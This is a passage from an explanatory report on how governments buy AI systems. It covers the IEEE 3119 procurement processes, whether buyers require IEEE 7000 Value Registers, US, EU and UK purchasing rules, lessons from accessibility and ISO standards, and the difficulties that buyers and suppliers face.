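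| Vendor evaluation | Can this company manage its risks? | A score for governance, with evidence |
| Solution evaluation | Does this product work here, and safely? | A trial on the city's own past applications |
| Contract negotiation | Which promises become binding? | The clause above |
| Contract monitoring | Is the product still doing what the city bought it for? | A yearly test, and a review of complaints |

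The standard treats the vendor and the solution separately because a well-run company can sell a poor product, and a product can do well in a demonstration even if nobody at the company is responsible for its failures. The drafts had only five processes. IEEE's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* describes the later addition of solicitation preparation as significant because it lets buyers ask early about matters such as data transparency and how mature the vendor's governance is.

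IEEE's training course comes with vendor evaluation rubrics, risk registers and monitoring templates. A rubric describes what a bidder must show for each score, so that evaluators don't just record an impression. For stakeholder involvement, a city might give 0 for no evidence, 1 for a list of the groups consulted, 2 for dated records that trace remarks to changes in the design, and 3 if the city may also contact the participants. Two evaluators could still disagree over whether a record shows a real change, but they would be applying the same criterion.

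Gisele Waters, who chaired the working group, and Cari Miller, another of its leaders, explained the standard on *AI for Government*, a podcast from NASPO, the association of US state procurement officials. They said the standard contains more than 26 tools. Miller told a story that shows why monitoring belongs in the process. A local government fitted garbage trucks with an AI system to detect potholes, which was cheap because the trucks drive down every street, but the system also began to report the camps of homeless people. A workshop under IEEE 7000 might have predicted this if someone had thought to invite people who sleep outdoors, while contract monitoring could catch it even if nobody had thought to invite them.

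### Trials of IEEE 3119, and its link to IEEE 7000

Very little evidence shows whether IEEE 3119 improves what governments buy. While the standard was still a draft, its developers looked for public bodies willing to test it in a "sandbox", a protected trial with relaxed rules. According to Sumability's *New IEEE Standard Aims to Strengthen AI Procurement with Sandbox Testing Approach*, the developers talked to 12 agencies and found two promising partners, an EU agency and a group of British local authorities. Both would have needed lengthy approvals, and no trial results seem to have appeared.

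The closest case to an adoption is in Australia, where staff of the Queensland Ambulance Service took IEEE's course and recommended that their executive committee adopt IEEE 3119 as a foundation for buying AI. The source is a testimonial on the page that sells the course, and the recommendation doesn't show that the service has bought anything under the standard.

In IEEE's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement*, written when the IEEE 3119 project began in 2021, Waters recalls that IEEE approached her because of her work on IEEE 7000. She says that both standards take the general principles of *Ethically Aligned Design* into account. But IEEE doesn't include IEEE 7000 in its list of frameworks that IEEE 3119 aligns with, which names the EU's AI Act, NIST's framework, Japan's guidelines for business and ISO/IEC 42001.

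The scope of IEEE 3119 also limits its connection to IEEE 7000. The original plan included systems that governments develop themselves or with companies, and a public body could follow IEEE 7000 on those from the first day. The published version covers only commercial products and services. A city could follow all of IEEE 3119 without encountering IEEE 7000's Value Register, though it could easily add one to its rubric.

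A third document, P7024, may bring procurement into the 7000 series itself. It covers the procurement, testing and life-cycle management of forensic technologies, and IEEE SA lists it as under development. Courts rely on these tools, so a defendant's lawyer might one day ask whether the police followed the standard when they bought them.

### Buyers that name IEEE 7000

No published tender or contract seems to make IEEE 7000 a condition. Private contracts are mostly confidential, so some may require it without outsiders knowing. In the best-documented commercial project, for the Austrian education provider, the consultants proposed the standard rather than the provider.

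NATO lists IEEE 7000 in an online catalogue of technical standards. The entry, created in December 2024, consists of an abstract, a few dates, a link, and IEEE's name as publisher. It mentions no project that has used the standard and doesn't require anyone to use it. The listing makes it easier for NATO officials to find IEEE 7000 and cite it in a requirement, but suppliers have nothing to comply with until someone does so.

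The other connection is the Future Combat Air System, a joint French, German and Spanish programme for a fighter jet and accompanying drones. Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up a forum on the responsible use of technology in it. The forum's website hosts a draft manuscript of Spiekermann and Winkler's 2020 article on VBE. The article's case study is the telemedicine start-up, so it is not evidence that anyone applied the method to a weapon. Airbus staff used ALTAI, the European checklist, for a first assessment of possible uses of AI in the system.

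A combat aircraft would be a hard test for IEEE 7000 because the people with most at stake include those it might kill, and no defence ministry will consult them. But a ministry pays for development from the start and can demand any record it wants, so it has far more power over the design than the city has over its screening tool.

### Public purchasing rules in the US, the EU and the UK

Since 1996, US federal agencies have been legally required to use standards from bodies such as IEEE where practical, instead of writing their own. But this matters only when an agency wants a standard on the subject, and current federal AI policy mostly calls for other things.

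The main guidance is an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, summarized in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit for Congress. Under the memorandum, agencies should bring together buyers, engineers, lawyers and experts on privacy and civil rights. Their contracts should cover government data, intellectual property, privacy and dependence on a single vendor. The memorandum encourages agencies to test AI before they buy it but doesn't call for them to find out whose values the AI affects.

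GSA's clause goes further because it binds suppliers directly. GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), instructed contracting officers to insert the clause in every contract for AI capabilities. A revised draft in June covered large language models that process government data. As PubKGroup summarizes that draft, the government would own its data, and suppliers could not train models on it and would have to report incidents within 72 hours. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these duties would pass down the whole supply chain, to companies that have no contract with the government.

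Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and includes changes that industry groups had requested. The clause shows that a buyer can impose detailed conditions on AI companies within months, without a new statute. GSA used this power to protect the government's data, and it could use the same kind of clause to require a Value Register.

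Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, a public buyer may refer to a standard but must add the words "or equivalent" and consider a bidder's evidence that another method achieves the same result. British law has a similar rule. A public buyer in either place therefore can't insist on IEEE 7000, and a bidder could offer a well-documented use of Value Sensitive Design instead. The directive ranks international standards above purely national ones, so a European buyer would do better to cite the joint ISO/IEC/IEEE edition.

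| | Main rules and guidance | What they rely on | Role of IEEE 7000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | 2025 memorandum; GSA clause of 2026 | Contract terms on data, testing and vendor lock-in | None specified; agencies may add it |
| EU | 2014 directive; model contract clauses for AI, updated in 2025 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems | Possible evidence, always "or equivalent" |
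| UK | Procurement Act 2023; guidance on AI purchases | Disclosure by bidders; the government's own transparency standard | Possible evidence, always "or equivalent" |

The EU's voluntary model clauses have a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for others. They commit the supplier by contract to duties such as risk management, logging and human oversight, which helps public bodies now, before those duties apply by law. A supplier could use its Value Register as evidence that it has managed risk as promised, but the evidence would have the same gaps that an authority would find under the AI Act.

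### Accessibility: a standard that buyers had to use

Federal agencies in the US already apply a private standard on one human value, accessibility, when they buy technology. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires them to buy and use information technology that people with disabilities can use. Since 2018 the rules have incorporated the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which the World Wide Web Consortium, a private body, publishes as voluntary recommendations. Suppliers use a standard form to report how far their products conform, and many now publish the form for all customers. The EU has its own accessibility standard, EN 301 549, originally written for public purchases of information technology.

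Procurement can therefore make a voluntary standard on a value part of ordinary business, but it doesn't ensure good results. In GSA's government-wide assessment for 2023, fewer than 30% of the most-viewed federal web pages, documents and other items fully conformed. Agencies produce much of this content themselves, so suppliers aren't responsible for all of the failures. Even so, the result is poor for a rule that has a statute behind it, testable criteria, and employees and citizens who can file complaints. IEEE 7000 has none of these advantages. Judging whether a workshop was any good takes a long conversation, far more than the minute a tester needs to check whether an image has a text description.

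### How ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 spread

ISO 9001, on quality management, is closer to IEEE 7000 because it also prescribes a process. In *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, Charles Corbett (2006) used survey data from firms in nine countries to test how the standard spread. European companies were the first to certify in large numbers. The evidence was consistent with companies that exported to Europe certifying next and then asking their own suppliers for certificates, which would spread the standard beyond the direct suppliers of the buyers who first demanded it.

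In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were much less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries didn't. The matching makes the comparison fairer, but well-run companies may still be more likely to certify.

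Other research found that many companies do the paperwork and little else. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, surveyed certified firms in China. How seriously a firm followed ISO 9000 in daily work depended on what its customers wanted, how closely they monitored it, and whether it expected them to punish violations. Deepa Aravind and Christmann (2011) similarly found that, among plants certified to ISO 14001, those that had implemented the standard well improved their environmental performance more than those that had implemented it badly.

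For the city, the audit right and the remedy therefore matter more than the line in the tender. If the city asks for a Value Register and files it without reading it, suppliers will soon learn that the contents don't matter. Two phone calls to workshop participants each year would cost the city almost nothing and give the supplier a reason to hold real workshops.

Public purchasing can also influence companies that never sell to the government. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examined Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private standard for green construction. Private developers in those cities then adopted LEED more often, and more local professionals qualified in it. If a few large cities asked for Value Registers, local software developers might likewise learn to write them, and universities would have a better reason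 to teach the method. This would strengthen the professional norm, which barely exists today. The comparison is limited, however, because tenants recognize a building's LEED rating, while no customer yet chooses software by its Value Register.

### Buyers who don't know what to ask for

The city needs someone who can judge the register, and public bodies are short of people with that skill. GAO examined 13 AI purchases in detail, and officials at all five agencies it spoke to said limited access to technical experts was a problem. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a team buying software to support decisions on benefits struggled to set effective criteria for choosing a vendor. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a planning tool through an existing contract to save time, then found that the terms didn't let it require tests after the award.

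The agencies were also not learning from one another. Four of them had no policy requiring staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, so a team that wrote a good testing clause had no regular way to share it. All four agreed to change this.

Suppliers can exploit such gaps. Sanchez-Graells's *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?* discusses a report in which vendors complained that competitors win contracts by quoting whichever performance measure makes their product look best. Buyers often can't tell which measure matters, and the industry has no common measures. A Value Register helps a little, since a layperson can see from it that no applicant with a career gap took part, but it takes more knowledge to see that a 95% threshold has been set for the wrong measure.

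Sanchez-Graells, a specialist in procurement law, concludes that contracts are the wrong tool for regulating how the public sector uses AI. In *Implementation Challenges for the Procurement Act 2023*, he proposes an independent authority with mandatory requirements instead. A Jotwell review of his work adds a reason that applies directly to IEEE 7000, which is that companies may shape standards for commercial gain where public goals are hard to define. The Open Contracting Partnership (2024) published a comparison between buying AI and buying toys for schools, which can be dangerous because of their paint or how small children use them. Schools rely on safety law rather than employing a chemist to test the paint.

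The comparison works well for hazards that are the same everywhere, but less well where the harm depends on the setting. For example, a tool may be fair to most applicants but not to those in a town where the main factory has just closed, and a national authority may not know about the closure as the city does. An authority could set the minimum and leave local conditions to the contract, but much of the pressure on suppliers would then come from law.

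### Suppliers who can refuse, and suppliers who can't afford it

Even a buyer that knows what terms it wants may not get them. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to GSA's revised draft in August 2026. GSA had already conceded some points. Its first draft would have let the government use a contractor's AI system for any lawful purpose. The June revision dropped this term, protected trade secrets from the documentation duties, and gave suppliers written notice and time to correct a failure before the government could end the contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

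Most of these concessions were reasonable, and the clause in this section also gives the supplier time to correct its mistakes. But if the US government has to bargain over such terms, a city of 80,000 people won't persuade a large AI company to hold workshops with the city's job applicants. The city may not even get the chance to ask. GAO describes a chatbot that a vendor added to GSA's building maintenance software without GSA requesting it. Waters warns that free trials have a similar effect, because staff come to depend on a tool, which makes it hard to drop, and the buyer never held a tender in which to set conditions.

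Small suppliers, by contrast, can't refuse the condition but may not be able to afford it. If the process costs a company €40,000 in staff time, that is 20% of a €200,000 contract but only 0.4% of a €10 million one. A strict requirement could therefore drive away a small firm that would have listened to applicants and leave the city with a large one that has compliance staff. The Professional Services Council (2026), which represents US government contractors, asked GSA for a phased introduction and lighter compliance burdens for much the same reason. The city could require the full process only for tools that affect people's jobs, benefits or health, and could pay for the workshops as a separate item in the contract.

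Buyers can also work together. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José founded in 2023, had over 850 public agencies as members by August 2025, and they had shared more than a hundred contracts that other agencies can buy from. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes two of its templates, a factsheet on the AI system that the vendor fills in and a set of standard contract clauses. An easy first step would be to add a question to the factsheet asking whether the vendor keeps a Value Register and will show it to the buyer. Small firms could answer it with almost no effort, and the responses would show how many vendors have one.
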